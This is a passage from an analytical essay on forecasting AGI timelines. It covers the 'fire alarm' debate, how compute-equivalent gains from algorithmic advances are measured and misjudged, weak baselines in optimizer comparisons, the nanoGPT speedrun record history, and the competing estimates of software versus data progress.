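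One commenter on the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 comes up. The comparison holds if AGI depends on a single lucky idea that could come at any time. But if AGI depends partly on something that accumulates in public, such as training compute, the expected wait shrinks as the total grows.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that even fires seldom have alarms of the kind Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an actual alarm rang, and people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. Grace agreed that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but she thought they usually do respond eventually, because evidence accumulates, people argue about it and a few are willing to look silly. Scientists became worried about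 the ozone layer and genetic engineering in roughly this way. She added that people build fire alarms, and that an institution could decide in advance which developments should make it act.

Events since Yudkowsky wrote support his claim that there is no agreed sign of imminent AGI. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving as once-proposed signs. Machines have now managed all of them, and people still disagree about whether AGI is close. The same page gives Olympiad gold as a typical example of a possible alarm, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

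Grace was right that opinion could move without an alarm. In two surveys a year apart, cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Hinton, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though they had not agreed on when AGI would arrive. Yudkowsky had said that talk of AGI within 10 or 15 years might become respectable shortly before AGI arrived, so the shift also fits his account if AGI is now close.

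Sarma and colleagues propose something like the alarm Grace had in mind. They suggest that governments revisit any plan that assumes a long timeline once AI can complete several-week software projects without help or automates more than half of AI research. The second trigger would depend on the laboratories' own figures.

### Advances that look modest at small scale

Most researchers test new ideas on small models because large ones cost too much. This works if a method gives the same percentage saving at every size, but some methods don't, so a university can drop an idea that a large company should adopt. Suppose a new design needs 25% more compute than the old one in a university experiment at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which makes it 0.8 times as efficient. If its relative efficiency doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute, it will be 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.2 times at 10²²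 and 6.4 times at 10²⁴.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over an older recurrent design grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance. The gains from later refinements to the transformer did not grow in this way. A forecaster should therefore look for results at several sizes and check whether the gap is widening. The gap can also narrow, and an idea that does better on handwritten digits may not improve a frontier model at all.

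Companies with the most compute find out first which methods improve with scale. They also have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

### What companies keep private

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its mix of training data and the compute used. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld these details and the training method, citing competition and safety. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that observers had to guess how o1 was trained.

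Google, which published the transformer in full, has also become more guarded about publishing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics use to grade what AI companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall comes from new questions and newly added companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

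Outsiders can still learn something from the products. ARC Prize found that o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 for GPT-4o, which reflects the extra computation behind each answer. Prices are a rougher clue. Amodei noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. Better algorithms probably explain part of that drop, but cheaper chips or thinner profit margins may also have contributed.

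Rivals eventually reveal much of what companies don't publish. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, observe that developers of cheaper open models have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year. That delay hardly matters to a forecaster with a thirty-year horizon, but it could hide a large part of the remaining progress from one who thinks AGI may be three years away. It could hide even more if companies stop releasing their best systems, since rivals would not know what to copy.

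New laws in the European Union and California give officials more information than the public, and neither requires companies to announce new training methods. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to document their design, training methods and compute, and to give regulators this documentation on request. Developers must also notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the main training information they must publish is a summary of the data. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

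Secrecy also makes silence weaker evidence that no breakthrough has happened. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some laboratory has made a particular breakthrough in the past six months. If laboratories publish freely, and outsiders would have had a 90% chance of hearing about it, hearing nothing lowers the probability of the breakthrough to 4%. If secrecy cuts outsiders' chance of hearing to 40%, hearing nothing lowers that probability only to 20%.

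### A checklist for the first week

In the first week, most of the evidence will be missing. A forecaster can revise the forecast slightly at once, note which of these questions are still open, and set a date to return to them, perhaps three months later.

- Has anyone outside the company reproduced the result? A reviewer rebuilt the transformer before the conference took place, while a public match for o1 took four months. If the company has withheld the method, the lack of a replication is weak evidence against it.
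- Are rival laboratories adopting it? Praise costs nothing, but a training run ties up expensive chips. The rivals' next few releases are better evidence than their researchers' comments on social media.
- Does it help on tasks that the developer did not tune it for? The cleanest comparison is with the same company's previous model, on questions that neither has seen. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics and coding, but not for some writing tasks.
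- Does the advantage survive at equal compute, and does it grow with scale? Kolmogorov–Arnold networks lost most of their appeal when researchers gave ordinary networks the same budget. If the announcement covers only one model size, nobody outside can yet tell whether the method will matter at the frontier.

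## Measuring the size of one advance

A new method may beat the old one at equal compute by 5% or by a factor of ten, and these two results should move a forecast by very different amounts. Researchers measure the difference with the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, f(C), where C is the compute the old method uses to train a model and C/f(C) is the compute the new method needs to train an equally good one. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute.

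*Puro-2B* (2026) describes a language model that a small laboratory trained on consumer graphics cards. The laboratory estimated that a change to its optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.19. At that rate, a run that would have used 1.68 × 10²² FLOP would need 1.41 × 10²² FLOP, a saving of 16%. But the laboratory measured the gain on models trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the full run used about 700, so the estimated saving is right only if the gain holds over much longer training.

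### Reading the gain off two curves

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. Researchers score the predictions with a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives the correct token a higher probability. To measure a gain, they train models of several sizes with the old method, plot each model's loss against its training compute, and fit a curve through the best results. They repeat this with the new method. Then they choose a loss, use the curves to find how much compute each method needs to reach it, and divide the old method's compute by the new method's.

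The curves usually fit a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, and E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. If both methods have the same E and α, the gain is the same at every scale. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found almost exactly this when comparing Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, with AdamW, the standard optimizer. Both had an α of about 0.05, and Muon reached a loss of 2.635 with 1.55 times less compute (uncertainty range 1.49 to 1.63).

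Such a small α makes gains hard to measure. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss then changes the estimated compute by about 40%. A gain of 1.1 lowers the loss by only half a percent. Researchers can create or hide a gain of that size by choosing slightly worse settings for one method than for the other.

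### Gains that grow with scale

When the two curves have different slopes, one number can't describe the gain. The best-studied case is the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, a recurrent design. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. The largest of these models was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3.

The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a harder target of 4.4. Both targets are easy by current standards, since even a loss of 4.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1.2%.

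The transformer's advantage grows because its loss above the floor falls faster with compute. With the floor subtracted, the fitted exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM trained with compute C has a loss above the floor proportional to C^(−0.067). To match it, the transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, which is proportional to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

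If the curves keep their slopes, the gain was about 77 at 2017 compute levels, estimated from the fits at a few times 10¹⁹ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs in an earlier version of the study used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 77 relies on extrapolating to several hundred times more compute. It is still plausible, since one earlier estimate for roughly that scale was 60 and another was between 20 and 50.

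Extrapolations to later years are much shakier. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360-fold total gain from all the advances they reviewed, at 2023 compute levels. When they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers, and a similar effort might have made the LSTM's curve steeper.

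A gain can depend on scale even when the network's design stays the same. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that model size and training data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to the later advice. It gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and more than 40 at 10²⁵. The last figure assumes that developers would have followed the 2020 advice at that scale, which is doubtful. But a forecaster who saw only tests at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have missed the advance.

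Because gains depend on scale, a measured gain can also rise when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer each year with the same algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the old method and the amount of compute.

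### How large advances tend to be

Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that every frontier company regularly discovers "compute multipliers". He said that small ones (about 1.2x) are frequent, medium ones (about 2x) turn up sometimes, and very large ones (about 10x) come "every once in a while". He gave no list of examples, so outsiders can't check how often each size occurs, but as the head of Anthropic he has seen results that they haven't.

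Published experiments support his view of the small ones. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing individual components to measure what each contributes. A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a gain of 1.17. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent each token's position in the text, gave 1.44. The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it. The effects of even these simple changes are hard to measure precisely, and other researchers' estimates for rotary encoding range from 1.1 to 1.7.

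Reasoning models are a candidate for the 10x category. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The researchers fitted a curve relating the compute used for OpenAI's earlier models to their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. They extended the curve to o1's score and divided the implied compute by GPT-4o's, which gave a gain of about 9x. After adding two mathematics benchmarks and some Anthropic models, they settled on a central estimate of 10x, with individual results between 1x and 100x.

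That estimate depends on guesses about which reasoning model was built from which ordinary one. It also leaves out the compute used to run the models. In the Anthropic models, about half of the improvement came from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer, which increased its output by a factor of 10 to 20. Developers had therefore partly shifted compute from training the model to running it. The gain also varied by task, and reasoning made essentially no difference on roughly a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined.

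Epoch AI thought the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 77 for the transformer suggests the opposite. The first estimate uses exam scores and the second uses loss, and the two were made at very different scales, so comparing them doesn't show which breakthrough was bigger.

### Converting a gain into months

A forecaster can compare a gain with the usual pace of software progress by asking how long the field would normally take to achieve it:

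months = 12 × log(gain) ÷ log(yearly rate)

If the usual rate of progress is threefold a year, a twofold gain equals 12 × log 2 ÷ log 3, or about 7.6, months of progress. The result depends heavily on the yearly rate, which researchers don't agree on.

| Gain from one advance | At 3x a year | At 10x a year | At 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 2 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 2x | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2 months |
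| 10x | 25 months | 12 months | 6.7 months |

The rate of 3x a year comes from a 2024 study of pre-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. Across that range, a tenfold gain could equal between 7 and 40 months of progress. The highest rate in the table comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute, so it measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that somebody has usually reached already. Catching up may be much faster than progress at the frontier, so this rate is probably the wrong one for sizing a frontier advance.

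Amodei applied this kind of reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, after its low training cost astonished observers. He assumed that the cost of a given capability fell fourfold a year, and judged that V3 was about a factor of two behind American models from a year earlier, so a cost eight times lower than theirs would be "totally normal". The normal saving would have been sixfold if he had assumed a threefold trend, and twentyfold if he had assumed a tenfold one. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down V3. His method is still good, because it measures how much cheaper the model is than the trend would predict.

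The table also doesn't show how much sooner AGI will arrive. The background rate already includes past breakthroughs, so a tenfold gain every few years may be part of the trend. Amodei wrote that companies spend the savings from such gains on training smarter models, so a gain doesn't usually lower their spending.

### Weak baselines

Every reported gain depends on how well the researchers used the old method. They have good reason to search for the best settings for their new method and much less reason to do so for the old one, so part of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

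This has happened repeatedly with optimizers. Inventors often claimed that their new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) retested 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time until no change helped. They then used the results to predict good settings for the largest models.

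Many earlier comparisons used AdamW settings copied from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by correcting one of these settings, the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. That speedup is as large as most of the gains claimed for new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast and no longer improved average benchmark scores. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers could change late in training, so the one that leads halfway through may not be the best at the end.

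A November 2026 test of a refinement to Muon found a similar problem. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measured a gain of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but only 1.03 when each was tuned separately. The small remaining advantage in loss grew by about 40% as the models became eight times larger. However, the largest model had only 15 million active parameters (those used for each token), far too few to show whether the refinement matters in a frontier model.

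The problem extends beyond optimizers. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many published modifications of the transformer in the same software and tested them on the same tasks. Most didn't improve performance meaningfully. Many of those that did were minor changes or had been developed in that same software. A modification may therefore work for its inventors but fail elsewhere because of details they didn't report.

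Bad tuning can also make a good method look worse than it is. Settings that suit a small model often don't suit a large one, and researchers can rarely run a full search at large scale. When Qiu and colleagues adjusted the settings for model size in a principled way, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the adjustment was wrong.

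This may explain part of the decline that Wen and colleagues found. They checked their predicted settings for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predictions were close to the best. If their predictions for Muon were even slightly worse, Muon's measured advantage would have shrunk, because with an α of 0.05, the difference between a gain of 1.4 and one of 1.1 is only about 1.2% of the loss.

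### Muon in very large models

Wen and colleagues extended their curves to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at that size, at least with the usual amount of data. Several companies have used Muon to train much larger models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Muon for most parts of its model because the model learned faster and trained more stably with it. According to Xin, Microsoft AI used Muon for the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2.

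Companies risk a lot of money when they change the optimizer in a run of that size. Their choice is better evidence than an extrapolation from models with at most 1.2 billion parameters, and it makes the prediction that the new optimizer would lose to AdamW look wrong for large models in general. But a forecaster can't infer from it whether the gain is 1.1 or 2, because a company might switch for stability alone.

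Moonshot also had some luck. *Dion3* (2026), which proposes a less compute-intensive alternative, explains that Muon does extra calculations on whole matrices of parameters, and that these require a lot of computation when the matrices are large. Kimi's design kept most of its matrices small even at a trillion parameters. The training software of the time also happened to store the model in a way that suited Muon, but later versions store it differently. A company with a different design might have gained less.

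Because of the extra calculations, Muon's gain also depends on whether researchers compare optimizers by data or by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison that gave both the same data, on two language models and two image-recognition models. When the comparison used training time instead, AdamW led on language because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the time. This is an extreme case from small experiments, and Wen and colleagues cite work that cut the extra computation to under 10%. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a steady advantage per training step in larger, image-generating models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but slower steps still offset part of it.

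In *Survey of Optimizers*, Xu (2026) concludes that methods like Muon are a real advance but that nothing replaces AdamW in every setting. Xu gives the example of an optimizer that needs 20% fewer tokens but takes 5% longer per step, so its gain is 1.25x in tokens and 1.19x in time. A forecaster's notes on Muon might therefore replace the original claim of 2x with the more useful "about 1.4x over tuned AdamW, in tokens, up to 1.4 billion parameters, disputed".

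### What the measure leaves out

The compute-equivalent gain assumes that the old method could match the new one with enough compute, which is not always true. If the old method's performance levels off below the target, f(C) has no value there, and the gain is undefined or, informally, infinite. For example, no amount of pre-training can give a model information about this morning's events, but a model with web search may retrieve it in seconds. The gain from web search is undefined on questions about today's news, though it may be close to 1 on questions about the French Revolution.

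Very large finite gains can be almost as hard to interpret. Epoch AI warns that the compute behind such a figure may be "purely fictional", because there isn't enough text to pre-train a model many orders of magnitude larger than today's. A gain of 1,000 on some benchmark would then correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out. A forecaster should treat it as a sign of a new ability rather than convert it into months of progress.

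Some important advances barely affect measures based on training compute. FlashAttention, a faster way to run the transformer's attention step on a chip, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Training a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful but doesn't make pre-training more efficient. Other changes mainly stop large training runs from failing. Gundlach and colleagues list several advances of these kinds and conclude that training compute captures only part of algorithmic progress.

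A gain measured at launch also can't show how far a new kind of training will go. For this reason, Amodei separated compute multipliers from changes in what developers scale up, such as the move to reinforcement learning on chains of thought. He wrote that in January 2025 companies were spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and that they were racing to spend hundreds of millions. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate describes the first models from that period. A forecaster has to measure such a breakthrough again as spending rises, because the first figure may reflect only the early gains.

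## Adding up many small advances

The optimizer Muon comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train one small language model as quickly as possible. The contest is useful to forecasters because its complete history shows how dozens of advances, most of them tiny, added up to a large one. In most AI research, separate teams publish gains over different baselines, so nobody can simply add the published gains to get the total.

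### A race to train one small model

Contestants race to train a model on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, until its loss falls to 3.28, roughly the level of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. They may change the network's design, the optimizer and the code. Anyone who beats the best time submits the full training program, which the next contestant can build on.

METR went through every record from May 2024 to March 2026. In that time, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, which made training about 31 times as fast. On average, each record improved on the previous one by 4.6%.

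Few of the actual steps were close to the average. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the record times, which had fallen to 204 seconds after the 18th entry. The first 18 records therefore made training 13 times as fast, a gain of about 16% per step. The next 59 made it only another 2.4 times as fast, or about 1.5% per step.

The early gains were large because contestants were catching up with published research. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

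METR also graded the ideas by how hard they were to think of. The easy and moderately hard ones contributed a factor of 21 out of the total 31, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the most original. The 12th record gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library, so a large effect didn't require a clever idea.

In a second study that July, METR (2026) estimated how much work the progress had taken. After the first 18 records, each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and no single step through April 2026 exceeded 8%. Before that, each 1% had cost only about $200, but that figure excludes most of the work, which other researchers had already done by inventing the techniques. The estimates are rough and rely partly on interviews with two contributors, who said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed and so don't appear in a list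 of records.

Progress was also uneven over time. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, and one observer later admitted thinking the contest had run out of improvements. The record then fell by a fifth in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account of that period, lists 16 changes, none of which saved more than about four seconds. The contributor came up with most of them as a hobby, after six months of looking at language models outside work.

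On 28 October 2026, Brunborg announced a cut from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in a single step. The new program retrieves hints based on n-grams (short sequences of tokens) and gives them to the model. This sixfold gain is larger than all the earlier gains since the start of 2025 combined. A forecaster who had studied only the small steps after the 18th record would have thought it almost impossible.

### Which advances reached large models

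Brunborg's hints may not help a frontier model much. A small model that trains for less than a minute spends much of that time learning which words tend to follow which, so a lookup saves it a lot of work. A frontier model learns these patterns early, using a tiny fraction of its training compute. Lookups could still be useful at larger scales in another form, and DeepSeek has explored a related idea in a design called Engram.

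Of the ideas in the first 77 records, METR classed only Muon as a breakthrough that others had widely adopted. Developers have used it to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Many of the other gains came from applying published research to the contest. The 31x gain therefore measures progress on one small task, and a forecaster can't assume that companies made the same gain with frontier models.

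AI agents contributed to four of the 77 records, each time alongside a human. One agent, Station, found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. METR found all four contributions fairly shallow, though not clearly shallower than recent human ones.

For its July study, METR had six AI models try to improve on the 78th record, at a cost of up to $10,000 per run. Repeated tests to rule out luck showed gains of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5, while the apparent gains of two older models disappeared. The contest's maintainer judged that much of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models.

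Agents have done better on a separate track that counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps in May, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The model built heavily on ideas that people had published during the contest. When the company required the agents to come up with new ideas, none beat the baseline. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a later test of 18 models, when the human record was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting point of 3,290 and the human record. GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Agents may therefore soon produce many small advances cheaply, even if they rarely have original ideas.

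### Why separate gains don't multiply

Multiplying gains works in the speedrun because contestants time the whole program at each record, but it often fails when researchers measure advances separately. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each of several changes and multiplied the results to predict that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. When they compared the two complete systems at the same loss, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. For four refinements made since the original transformer, the product was 3.55, but the measured gain from all four together was only 1.33.

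This can happen in two simple ways. Suppose an old system needs 100 units of compute to reach a target, and researchers discover changes A and B.

| | Old system | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B fix the same problem | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A and B work only together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The true combined gain is twofold in both rows. If A and B fix the same problem, adding either one to the old system gives a twofold gain, so multiplying their separate gains wrongly gives four. If they work only together, removing either one from the new system doubles the compute it needs, so multiplying again gives four.

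Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer and swapped in one older part at a time. The mismatch they found probably arose because the modern parts work well together. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into an otherwise modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T, which would lead a mechanic to overestimate how much of a century's progress came from engines.

Overlap also affects who gets the credit in the speedrun. If A and B fix the same problem, whoever adds A first sets an impressive record, and whoever tries B afterwards gains nothing. Some additions interfere with each other. When Prime Intellect had an agent remove components from its best program one at a time and retune some settings, the program improved by about 20 steps.

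A field can publish improvements for years without getting much better. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) examined a decade of research on search engines. Researchers in this field test their systems on shared collections of documents, so results from different years can be compared. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, yet there was little sign that search had improved overall. Most papers compared their method with a weak baseline, often worse than the median system from the original competition on the same documents. Only a handful beat that competition's best system.

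If ten papers each report a 10% gain and each builds on the one before, the total gain is 2.6-fold. If all ten start from the same weak baseline, the best available system may not have improved at all. A forecaster who adds up the gains in abstracts cannot tell these cases apart. Tests that run old and new systems side by side are a safer guide.

### Measuring the total as a residual

Researchers can estimate software progress without adding up individual advances. They estimate how much AI has improved in total and subtract the part due to extra compute, which leaves a residual. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth in output that isn't due to extra labour and capital. The economist Moses Abramovitz called this residual a "measure of our ignorance" about the causes of economic growth.

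The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected the training details and test results of hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a curve relating performance to model size, training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is the source of the often-quoted threefold efficiency gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues put the implied gain over the whole period at 22,000-fold.

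This method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. In a 2025 note, Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and that the error could bias the result in either direction. Suppose a model's score rises by one point whenever either its compute or the efficiency of its software grows tenfold. A company with ordinary software trains a model with 10²² FLOP, and the model scores 22. Another company, whose software is ten times as efficient, trains a model with 10²³ FLOP that scores 24. An analyst who assumes the two companies have equally good software will conclude that a tenfold increase in compute is worth two points. If scores at fixed compute then rise by one point in a year, the analyst will estimate that software became 3.2 times as efficient, when it actually became ten times as efficient.

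Now suppose the company with better software uses less compute. It trains with 10²² FLOP and scores 23, while the other company trains with 10²⁴ and scores 24. This time a hundredfold increase in compute seems to add only one point, so the analyst will mistake tenfold software progress for hundredfold progress.

In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, called this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his study had found. Other residual estimates have problems too. Studies that track the least compute needed to reach a given capability often have only a few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A growth rate estimated from those two models alone would be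 fivefold a month, or 244-million-fold a year.

The statistical method can also change the estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who built the common scale for benchmarks, estimated software progress at sixfold a year with one method and twentyfold with another.

Because of these problems, Anson Ho put a wide range, twofold to fiftyfold, around his best guess of tenfold a year. Several approaches pointed to fast progress, but he thought the evidence was too poor to support any particular number. Much of the uncertainty comes from post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it.

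Agreement between published rates may be weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months: one from Ho and Besiroglu's study of training compute, one that is a guess by Amodei, and one from the falling prices of open models. The estimates are of different quantities, which could easily have similar growth rates for different reasons.

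Even for a single small model, the measured gain depends on the unit. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Part of that gain came from getting more operations per second out of the same chips. METR cites two analyses that counted only operations and found a gain of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, or roughly 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish their rates of efficiency growth, which they consider one of the biggest unknowns in forecasting how far AI will speed up AI research.

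### Few large advances or many small ones

A residual gives the combined effect of many advances without showing whether most of it came from small ones or a few large ones. A forecast needs that distinction because progress from small advances should depend on how many researchers or AI agents are looking for them, while progress from a few large ones may come in sudden gains with long quiet periods between them.

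Gundlach and colleagues built their 3,360-fold total for 2023 from its parts, adjusting for the fact that separate gains do not multiply. The contributions are easier to compare as doublings, which can be added instead of multiplied. A 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 8.5 of them, and the 2022 advice to increase model size and training data together accounts for 1.9. These two changes make up 88% of the doublings, and all the other advances in the reconstruction add only 1.4.

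The total depends on a long extrapolation from small models. Epoch AI puts the extrapolation in an earlier version of the study at five orders of magnitude of compute. In their harshest test of the slopes, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between them by 25% and kept the rest of the formula the same, and the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two large changes accounted for most of the gains in all of these tests, so their dominance is better supported than the total.

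The 88% is also a share of only the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. A 22,000-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, so if that estimate is right, their reconstruction is missing 2.7 of them. If small advances account for all 2.7, the two large changes' share falls to 72%. Some advances are probably missing, because Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of small changes and had no access to methods that companies keep secret. Amodei, who has access to some of those methods, said that small gains are frequent.

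People can also disagree about whether the transformer was one advance, because it combined attention with several existing techniques. It looks like a huge jump if the whole design counts as one invention, but like a successful combination of smaller ideas if the components are counted separately. The jump is the more useful description for a forecaster, because the large gain appeared only when researchers put the parts together.

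Gundlach and colleagues argue that growing compute made two old ideas more valuable each year. If they are right, software progress would slow down without ever-larger training runs, even if researchers kept working just as hard.

### The case for better data

If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Both models are transformers, and Anson Ho doubted that design changes could explain such a large gain. He thought most of it came from better data.

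He credited Beren's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) with the best argument for this view. GPT-2 learned from lightly filtered web pages, while developers now process their training text heavily, add synthetic data generated by other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. But Beren saw signs that algorithms were beginning to matter more, including reinforcement learning, new network designs and the adoption of the Muon optimizer.

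Some of the gains from data partly reflect how compute is counted. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using about 3% of its training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold comes from leaving out the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability, but it is less clear how much it helps at the frontier.

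Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a September 2026 experiment that compared data and algorithms directly. The experimenters trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7.

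The podcast describes the gain from data as 3.24 times as large as the gain from the recipe. Measured in doublings, the difference is smaller, at 3.6 for data and 1.9 for the recipe. Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, but changing both together produced a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

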